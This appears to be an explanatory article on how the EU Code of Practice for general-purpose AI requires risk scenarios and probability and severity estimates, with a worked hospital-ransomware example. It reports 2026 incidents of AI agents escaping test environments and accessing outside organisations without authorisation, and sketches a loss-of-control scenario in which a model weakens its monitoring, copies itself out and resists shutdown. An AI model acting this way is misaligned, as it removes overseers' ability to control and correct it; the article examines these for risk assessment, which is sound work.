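# Risk scenarios and estimates of probability and severity in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

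## The Code of Practice and its steps for assessing systemic risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook meant to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different kinds of task. Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission, which published the final text on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the handful of providers whose models carry systemic risk, which is roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

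A provider that follows the Safety and Security chapter has to write scenarios for each systemic risk of its model and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. These duties are two steps in a longer procedure that ends with a decision about whether the model may go on the market. They exist because of how the AI Act defines risk.

### Which models count, and what their providers owe

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.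 The first condition narrows the definition considerably. For example, small and old models can write convincing phishing emails, so that harm is hard to call specific to the most capable models.

Capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is a hundred times lower, at 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A provider whose model exceeds the higher threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of a particular characteristic, and the Commission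 can amend the criteria as the technology develops.

The duties of these providers stand in the European Union's Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). Its first paragraph, Article 55(1), requires them to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
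- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Scenarios and estimates both stem from the duty to assess systemic risk in Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which mentions neither and sets out no method of assessment. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider who works out how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is has not yet assessed a risk in the legal sense. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, refers to this definition in its recitals (the introductory clauses that guide interpretation). If it is unclear how to read the chapter's list of risks,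 signatories should interpret it in light of probability and severity. The Act does not specify how precise a provider has to be about either.

### A voluntary route to compliance

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. The European Commission says on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. It also says that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported at the time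 of the confirmation that signatories could also expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines.

Adherence to the Code still "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, as Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's objectives. EU lawmakers took the same view in July 2026, when they amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and granting no presumption of conformity. The lawmakers therefore saw no strict need for the Commission to approve codes by implementing act (a binding decision that applies across the EU), and they removed that power. Providers can still rely on codes that have passed the adequacy assessment.

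So a signatory could produce every scenario and estimate in the prescribed form and still breach Article 55 if the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these providers) found the underlying assessment to be poor. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that hasn't signed the Code can comply without following the Code's procedure, but must demonstrate compliance through other means.

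As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) reports that xAI announced this decision in July 2025. The company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters, and TechInformed quotes its complaint that the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". TechInformed also noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese company. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list a year later.

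The figure of 21 signatories probably overstates how many companies the Safety and Security chapter affects. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant to a small number of providers, and a company may sign it without having or planning a systemic-risk model. The chapter's duties likely do not currently apply to most signatories.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office organised the drafting, and thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Three working groups produced the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance inside companies.

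An opening consultation in the summer of 2024 drew almost 430 submissions. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025, and took written comments on each from companies, academics and civil society groups. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply.

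### When the duties began, and when they began to bite

The obligations in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year, and providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order measures to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

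The AI Office used these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 obligations.

The requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies, and that the AI Office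 sent them formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

Lawyers whom Constantin cites dispute that the AI Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. The Commission could point to Article 55(1), which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. How far that wording overrides the exemption also matters for risk assessment, because it affects whether a provider's legal duty extends to harm that a model could do before release.

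### The assessment, step by step

A signatory starts by writing a Framework, which describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks across its models. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

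The provider then assesses risk in two ways. The first is continuous and fairly light. The provider runs automated tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training compute, monitors the model after release, and attends to serious incidents. If something worrying turns up, the provider deepens the assessment or starts a full one. The full assessment is the second way, and it includes the scenarios and estimates. Measure 1.2 divides it into four steps (the Code has broad Commitments, each containing more detailed Measures).

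**Identify the risks (Commitment 2).** The provider compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It draws on what it knows about this model and similar ones, on past incidents and near misses, and on anything relevant from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate and settles which ones really are systemic. Four risks go on the list whatever this exercise turns up, and the Code's term for them is "specified systemic risks":

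- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents*, where a model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes their effects worse.
- *Loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

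In practice, every provider under the chapter has at least four risks to assess. Under Measure 2.2, it develops risk scenarios for each risk it has identified. These scenarios are formally part of risk identification, so a provider should have described how the harm could occur before it starts the main analysis.

**Risk analysis (Commitment 3)** has five elements. The provider gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from research literature, incident databases, forecasts or expert panels. It evaluates the model. It carries out risk modelling, which builds on the scenarios and specifies the pathways from model to harm (Measure 3.3). It estimates the probability and severity of the risk (Measure 3.4). It also monitors the model after release, which provides new evidence for the other elements. The elements may overlap, and Samwald and colleagues expect that providers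 may need to go through them more than once. For example, an evaluation might show that the model fails at a stage of an attack on which the whole scenario depends. The provider would then have to revise the scenario before the estimate was meaningful.

**Decide whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4).** The provider compares each risk, and the overall risk from the model, with criteria it has set out and justified in its Framework, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. It has to take into account what it learned in the first two steps, including the scenarios and the estimate. These needn't determine the decision, because a provider can define its criteria in terms of the model's capabilities alone. If the risks are acceptable, the provider may proceed with developing, using and selling the model.

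**If the risks are not acceptable, the provider mitigates them and reassesses.** The provider also does this if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. It may have to hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it. It adds safety measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its outputs, and security measures against theft and unauthorised access. It then repeats the identification, analysis and decision with the new protections in place, though it can reuse any earlier work that is still valid.

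A signatory must complete at least one full assessment before placing a model on the market, and it must report the results to the AI Office. It must repeat the assessment if its grounds for judging the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if there is a substantial change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

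## Risk scenarios: what providers must describe, and why

One sentence of the Code, in Measure 2.2, requires signatories to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they have identified. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. Samwald and colleagues define such a scenario in the glossary as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which adds little. In practice, a scenario describes how a particular harm could come about, including who uses the model, what they do with it and who suffers.

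Cyber offence, one of the four specified systemic risks, could happen in different ways. In one scenario, criminal groups use a model to help them attack European hospitals with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. In another, a hostile state might use a model to attack the power grid. The attackers, victims and defences are so different that a provider would learn little from analysing the two scenarios together.

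The word "appropriate" gives providers discretion, but the glossary ties it to what is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A scenario too vague to support the later steps of the assessment would therefore not be appropriate. The recitals add that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A provider would presumably need to describe more scenarios, or describe them in more detail, for a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself than for one with mediocre coding ability.

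### How a scenario differs from a risk, a source and a test

Several terms in the Code sit close to "scenario". The hospital example helps to separate them:

| Term | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | The category of harm | Cyber offence |
| Risk source | A factor that might give rise to the risk, alone or with others | The model's skill at finding software flaws; weak security at hospitals |
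| Risk scenario | A situation in which the risk might materialise | Criminal groups use the model in ransomware attacks on hospitals |
| Risk modelling | A structured process for specifying the pathways to harm | Working out each step between the criminals' first prompt and the cancelled operations |
| Model evaluation | A technique for assessing risk, typically a test of the model | Measuring whether the model can break into a simulated hospital network |

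Sources are the easiest to confuse with scenarios. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists 37 potential sources: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 features of the model's release or surroundings. A provider that reports only "offensive cyber capabilities" has named a source but has not explained how it could lead to harm.

In testing, "scenario" is also used more loosely to mean a situation in which evaluators place the model. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports discussions of how providers should develop realistic scenarios to test models for harmful manipulation, for instance in chatbots, third-party applications and AI agents. A simulated chat with a voter would be one such scenario. Measure 2.2 calls for a broader account, for example of how thousands of chats with voters could distort an election.

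### How the drafters changed the clause

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, asked providers in Sub-Measure 9.1 to identify the pathways by which their model could produce each risk, and the probability of the risk materialising through those pathways. It did not require them to write scenarios. It also didn't define a pathway or name a method for finding one, so it's unclear how a provider would have done this.

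The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) filled both gaps. Measure 8.1 defined pathways as series of "interconnected events, conditions, or factors" that lead to a risk materialising, and it gave risk modelling as an example of a suitable method. The draft also moved estimation into a separate measure, so providers no longer had to attach probabilities to pathways. It still did not separately require providers to write scenarios, and it mentioned them only in passing. Measure 4.2, for example, let providers define their risk tiers (the levels of risk they use to decide what is acceptable) in terms of "harmful scenarios".

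The separate duty arrived in March 2025 with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose safety section Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and their vice-chairs wrote. They explained that stakeholders had asked for more clarity about risk identification, and that scenarios would improve the flow from identifying risks to analysing them. Measure II.3.2 was much more specific than the final text:

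- Providers had to write at least one scenario for each selected risk.
- They had to take into account reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses of the model, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful".
- Each scenario had to include the pathways to harm and the sources of the risk.

The AI Office could have checked a scenario against this list in minutes. But a minimum of one easily becomes the norm. A provider could have described the hospital attacks, ignored the power grid and still technically complied with the measure. Risk modelling also remained optional.

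The final Code removes all three requirements and requires only what is "appropriate". It moves the pathways to Measure 3.3, which makes risk modelling compulsory. Providers must use methods that are at least state of the art, build on their scenarios, and take into account what they have learned from identifying and analysing the risk. The definition of "state of the art" is also stricter. Industry consensus could settle what counted in the third draft, but the final glossary defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

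The final text is therefore looser about the scenario and stricter about the analysis that follows. This seems reasonable, since a list of required contents can't make a scenario a good one. But the AI Office loses an easy test. If a provider submits one thin paragraph on cyber offence, the AI Office can no longer point to a missing element and has to argue that the paragraph is inappropriate. The loss of the misuse clause may matter more. Nothing in Measure 2.2 now directs providers to look for harm caused by negligence, such as when a hospital gives an AI agent far too much access to its systems and the agent wipes the patient records.

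A harmful scenario can also no longer serve as a tier by itself, because Measure 4.1 requires providers to define tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add other metrics. The Model Report must describe the results of the risk modelling and of risk identification. The Code doesn't list scenarios separately among the report's contents, but they are part of risk identification, so the AI Office should see at least a summary of them.

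### Where scenarios matter later in the assessment

A scenario is the base for risk modelling, and it also affects how hard evaluators must push the model. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, refining the prompts or training it further. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to the scenario. They therefore have to get more out of the model if the hospital attackers are an established gang with its own programmers than if the attacker is a teenage amateur.

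This gives providers a reason to describe unskilled misusers in their scenarios. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted that some misusers might be unable to elicit a model's full capabilities. The final Code limits the problem by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, with the misuser's skill as a minimum. Still, a provider that leaves capable misusers out of its scenarios removes one of the clearest standards for judging whether its tests were rigorous enough.

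Scenarios can also affect whether a new model gets lighter treatment. Under Appendix 2.2, a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk when compared with a reference model, such as one that has already passed a full assessment. The provider then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk, among other exemptions. One condition is that the provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model.

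Vague scenarios make this condition easier to meet. If the scenario for the old model is "criminals misuse the model for cyberattacks", almost nothing a new model can do will look materially different. With a scenario such as "criminals with some programming skill use the model to adapt existing ransomware", a new model that can carry out the whole attack alone clearly needs a new scenario. The other conditions would catch many of these cases, because the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the old one's, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no known change that would materially increase the risk. But they are a poor substitute for a specific scenario when the danger comes from a new use that the benchmarks don't cover.

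### From a scenario to linked steps

"Criminal groups use a model in ransomware attacks on hospitals" is a scenario, but nobody can estimate its probability as it stands. A few such attacks are close to certain, and one that paralyses a country's health system is very unlikely. Risk modelling breaks the sentence into steps that a provider can examine one at a time. Four will do for this example:

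1. **The number of attempts.** How many times a year do criminal groups attack hospitals in the EU? A model could increase the number by helping newcomers start, or by letting each group attack more targets.
2. **The chance of success.** How often does an attempt lock a hospital out of its clinical systems? A model could help attackers find flaws in the hospital's software or write more convincing phishing emails.
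3. **The damage per success.** What do the ransom, the repairs and the cancelled treatment cost? A model might increase the damage by helping attackers find and destroy the backups.
4. **The chance of escalation.** How often does a successful attack grow into a crisis costing over EUR 1 billion, perhaps because it spreads through a supplier that hundreds of hospitals share?

An attack on one hospital would rarely affect the EU as a whole, so the fourth step connects the example to systemic risk. If there are *N* attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successful attacks is *N × p*. If each success escalates with probability *q*, the expected number of crises is *N × p × q*. The expected damage from successful attacks that don't escalate is roughly *N × p × D*, where *D* is the average damage of each one.

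Criminals attack hospitals without AI too, so the provider has to work through the steps twice, once with the model and once without it. The difference is the model's uplift, the increase it causes in the probability or severity of harm. The evidence differs from step to step. Incident databases help estimate the number of attempts and the usual damage, while model evaluations mostly help estimate the chance of success. There are few past cases of escalation, so a provider would have to rely heavily on expert judgement for that step.

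Engineers have long used diagrams to work out steps like these, and three kinds are particularly useful here. The Code doesn't prescribe any of them.

A **fault tree** starts from the harm and works backwards. The harm at the top is that the hospital loses its clinical systems, which happens if attackers get in *and* the backups fail. The attackers get in through a phishing email *or* an unpatched program *or* a supplier's account. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities at each "and". At an "or" whose three branches have probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance that at least one occurs is *1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)*. Building a fault tree is a good way to find routes that nobody had considered.

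An **event tree** works forwards from a first event, such as an attempted attack, and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. For an attack, the branches could depend on whether the attacker gets in, whether the security team notices and whether the backups work. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch, each conditional on what came before, gives the probability of the outcome at its end. This method suits the four steps above because they are already in chronological order.

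A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. It is the best of the three at handling causes that several steps share. For example, a hospital with a tiny IT budget is both easier to break into and less likely to have working backups. An analyst who treats those two failures as independent will underestimate how often they occur together. In a network, the budget is a variable with arrows to both. The drawback is that a network requires many more numbers. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

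All three diagrams are useful even before the provider adds numbers, because drawing them requires the provider to state which steps the harm depends on.

### What a provider could estimate from a published template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much these steps add. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the template for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code. It contains sample risk tiers with short explanations of the harm involved.

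The cyber tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. METR proposes measuring this by a 50 percent success rate on hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The harms it mentions include damage to critical infrastructure and large-scale data theft. An evaluator can test whether a model meets the tier's description, but nobody could estimate the risk from that description, because it doesn't specify an attacker, a victim or an amount of damage. In the hospital example, the test result would help estimate the chance of success but not the other steps.

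The tier for chemical and biological weapons comes closer. In it, non-experts try to develop, acquire or use such a weapon, and a model makes them significantly more likely to cause mass casualties, which the template defines as more than 100 deaths. That gives an estimator a type of attacker, an act and a threshold of harm. The main thing missing is the number of people who would try.

METR also excludes nuclear weapons from this tier, reasoning that nuclear material is extremely difficult to obtain and that a model couldn't overcome that obstacle. Scenario reasoning is most useful in cases like this, where one step that the model can't affect may be enough to rule out a pathway. A signatory would still need to write the reasoning down, because the Code requires it to identify nuclear risks.

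### Loss of control

The hospital example is an easy case because it involves known criminals and a long record of attacks. Loss of control is much harder because no model has yet caused large-scale harm by escaping human control. The security incidents of 2026, in which models broke into outside organisations during testing, are precedents for at most the early steps of such a scenario.

A provider can still write a scenario in which, for example, a company uses a model to write and review much of the company's code. The model weakens the software that monitors it, copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after the company tries to shut it down. METR's template lists several sabotage outcomes that could serve as steps, including subverting monitoring and secretly causing successor models to be misaligned. An event tree can put these steps in order, and evaluators can test some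 of them directly, for example by giving the model a chance to tamper with its monitoring.

The scenario gives less guidance than the hospital one in two respects. First, there is no human misuser whose skill the evaluators have to match, so more depends on the Code's other demand, to minimise the risk of the model deceiving them during tests. Second, the attempts aren't independent, as the decisions of two criminal gangs would be. A thousand copies of one model share the same training, so if one is inclined to evade its monitors, the others probably are too. Multiplying a small probability by the number of copies could then be badly misleading, because it might give a sensible average but hide that the attempts would tend to come all at once or not at all.

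The later steps, from an escaped model to large-scale harm, are mostly conjecture. Under the recitals, the precautionary principle applies where data is lacking, as it is here, and providers should consider where AI research is heading when they identify risks. A loss-of-control scenario may therefore need to include abilities that the current model lacks but an updated version could soon acquire.

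## Probability and severity: what the Code accepts as an estimate

Once a signatory has scenarios and has worked out the steps that lead to harm, Measure 3.4 requires it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. It must take into account what it learned from identifying and analysing the risk, and from tracking serious incidents. For example, if a gang used the model to break into a hospital, the signatory would have to reconsider its estimate in light of the attack.

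The measure is much less demanding about what the answer looks like. An estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and Samwald and colleagues give three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high";
- a matrix in numbers, which combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

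Providers may also use a probability distribution or any other adequate format. The Code doesn't define "semi-quantitative". In risk management the term usually means a numbered scale, such as 1 to 5, where each number stands for a range of probability or damage.

The one-word score fits poorly with the duty to estimate both probability and severity. "Moderate" could describe a frequent nuisance or a very improbable disaster, and a reader cannot tell which. The numerical example gives no time period, although a 5 percent chance of harm within a month is far worse than a 5 percent chance within a decade. It also does not specify whether the figures cover all harm of that kind or only the harm that the model adds.

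### The hospital attacks in numbers

The hospital example shows how much the choice of format can hide. All the inputs in this table are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks a year | 100 | 120 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 4% |
| Successful attacks a year | 2 | 4.8 |
| Average damage per success | EUR 50 million | EUR 50 million |
| Expected damage a year | EUR 100 million | EUR 240 million |
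| Share of successes that escalate into a crisis | 1% | 1% |
| Expected crises a year | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| Chance of at least one crisis in a year | 2.0% | 4.7% |

The last row assumes that crises happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number in a year is *λ*, the chance of having none is *e^(−λ)*, and the chance of at least one is *1 − e^(−λ)*. When *λ* is this small, the chance of at least one is almost equal to *λ*. The assumption would fail if many gangs exploited the same software flaw at once, because several crises might then fall in one year, leaving more years with none.

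The model increases the expected damage by EUR 140 million a year, mostly by raising the success rate. The expected damage would be EUR 120 million a year if only the number of attempts rose, and EUR 200 million if only the success rate doubled. The provider should therefore take the most care over the success rate.

Now suppose the provider reports the risk of a crisis in a matrix that uses words instead of numbers. Both 2.0 and 4.7 percent could reasonably count as "unlikely", and a crisis costing over EUR 1 billion is "high impact" either way. The provider would then enter the same result with and without the model, even though the model more than doubles the probability. A numerical band of 1–5 percent has the same problem, since it also contains both figures. To show the uplift, the provider has to report both figures or the difference between them, and Measure 3.4 doesn't explicitly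 require either.

The escalation rate is the least certain number in the table because there are so few past cases. If it could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 5 percent, the yearly chance of a crisis ranges from about 1 to 21 percent with the model and from about 0.4 to 10 percent without it. But for any escalation rate in that range, the model more than doubles the chance of a crisis. As long as the model doesn't affect escalation, the provider may therefore know the uplift fairly well while knowing little about the absolute risk.

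These figures also cover only one scenario, whereas Measure 3.4 calls for an estimate for cyber offence as a whole. If the provider puts the yearly chance of a crisis from an attack on the power grid at 1 percent, and the two scenarios are independent, the yearly chance of at least one crisis is *1 − (1 − 0.047)(1 − 0.01)*, or about 5.7 percent. That total omits any scenario the provider didn't think of.

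### Capability scores and forecasts

AI companies publish many numbers about their models, but most are capability scores, which are mainly relevant to one step of the hospital example, the chance of success.

Benchmark scores don't give the probability or size of any particular harm, so they wouldn't be enough for Measure 3.4, though they are easy to mistake for risk estimates. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four specified risks and rated 18 models on them. The models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers aggregated by worst case rather than by average. These ratings are useful evidence about the models, and the drop shows that an average can hide a model's worst results.

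Capability measures can also disagree with each other. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered a model for internal use only. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. But he describes a big jump on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where an earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 54.8 percent. Neither number is an estimate of harm, and a provider would have to decide which one matters for a given scenario.

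A provider can still use capability scores as inputs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a six-step method:

1. Define the risk scenarios.
2. Break them down into parameters that can take a number.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmarks.
5. Work out how much a given result on those indicators would change the parameters.
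6. Combine the parameters into an estimate, such as the probability that yearly cyber damage exceeds a certain amount.

The hospital table has the same structure but skips the fourth and fifth steps. A real provider would have to explain why a given benchmark score means that 4 percent of attacks succeed rather than 3 percent. This is hard to judge because a benchmark has no security team trying to remove the attacker.

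Separately, Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a provider's Framework to forecast when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Providers must include their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on forecasts they have produced jointly. According to Digital Watch, the signatories' taskforce, in which companies and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, considered these forecasts on 27 March 2026.

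A forecast might give a 70 percent chance that a provider will have a model in the next cyber tier by the end of 2027. This is the probability of reaching a capability, not of harm. The provider could be nearly certain that its next model will reach the tier and still consider an attack on hospitals unlikely, for instance because it plans to restrict access.

### How the drafters changed the clause

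The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to estimate the probability of each pathway and, separately, to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", but it did not require them to combine the two. The drafters seem to have noticed a problem, because they asked readers whether the word "severity" might cause confusion, given that the law defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

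The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* avoided the problem by leaving the words "probability" and "severity" out of the duty. Under Measure 8.2, providers had to estimate the "level of risk", using techniques that could be quantitative as well as qualitative, and compare the results with their risk tiers. Because they could define those tiers by capabilities alone, a provider could arguably have presented a set of test results as its level of risk. The draft included numerical performance indicators, but those for tiers and forecasts mostly measured whether the paperwork was complete. One was the percentage of unreached tiers for which the provider had estimated a timeline, with a target of 100 percent.

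The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* restored probability and severity, and Commitment II.4 stated that the purpose of risk analysis was to understand them. The drafters removed all performance indicators and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They explained that the indicators for some model evaluation measures were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could hit the target without doing the job properly.

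The Code came closest to requiring numbers in Measure II.4.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers had to state estimates in quantitative terms "where possible and appropriate". For the main risks, they also had to use best efforts to express these estimates through numerical indicators that tracked progress towards the risk tiers. Words could supplement the numbers, or replace them where numbers were inadequate. One example of a result was that a model had an "X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses", but another was simply a compilation of evaluation results and other information.

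The final text drops the preference for numbers, but it makes probability and severity part of the duty itself and no longer lists a compilation of test results among its examples. A provider can now give its estimate in a word or two, but it will have difficulty presenting a benchmark table as an estimate. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the Code's risk estimation "quantifies both the probability and severity of potential harms", which is an overstatement because the final text only permits numbers.

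### What the estimate decides

A high estimate doesn't automatically stop a release, because the risk tiers are defined by model capabilities. Measure 4.1 allows a provider to add risk estimates to a tier's definition but doesn't require it. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For systemic risks other than the four specified, the provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

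Earlier drafts let providers rely more on estimates when defining tiers. The second draft let them define tiers by expected harm alone, and the third draft also allowed quantitative estimates of risk. When revising the clause on forecasts, the drafters cited stakeholder feedback that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. The same concern probably explains why the final tiers start from capabilities.

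The Code sets no maximum probability or amount of damage. A provider could therefore estimate a 4.7 percent yearly chance of a hospital crisis and still release the model because the model hasn't reached the top cyber tier. But the provider's decision must take the risk analysis into account, and its Framework must justify why using the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

For example, suppose a tier begins when a model solves half of a set of hacking challenges. This keeps the risk acceptable only if a model scoring just below that threshold couldn't do too much harm, and the provider needs some kind of estimate to know whether that's true.

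The provider must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose the hospital provider accepts a yearly chance of a crisis of up to 5 percent. An estimate of 4.7 percent is below the limit, but almost any serious margin would push it over. It's much less clear what a margin would be for an estimate of "unlikely". Under the Code, the margin should also reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which providers can check only if their past estimates were specific enough to turn out wrong.

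The result depends heavily on what "without the model" means. Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider consider advancing its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. The AI Office emphasised that providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

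The hospital example shows a possible reason for caution. If a rival's model already lets 4 percent of attacks succeed, a provider that includes that model in its baseline may find that its own model adds almost no risk. The rival could do the same with the provider's model, and neither company would count the harm.

### Who sees the estimate

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to include its estimates, with a justification, in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The provider must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. For example, if safeguards cut the attackers' success rate from 4 to 3 percent, the provider could report a 3.5 percent yearly chance of a crisis with safeguards and 4.7 percent without them. It must also detail the safety margin and describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasons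 for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A provider acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report straight away. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but needn't contain the estimates, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

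The public may never see a provider's estimates. Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report has to describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, which a provider could likely do without giving any probability. Providers may also remove sensitive commercial information, and they needn't publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

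### What companies publish

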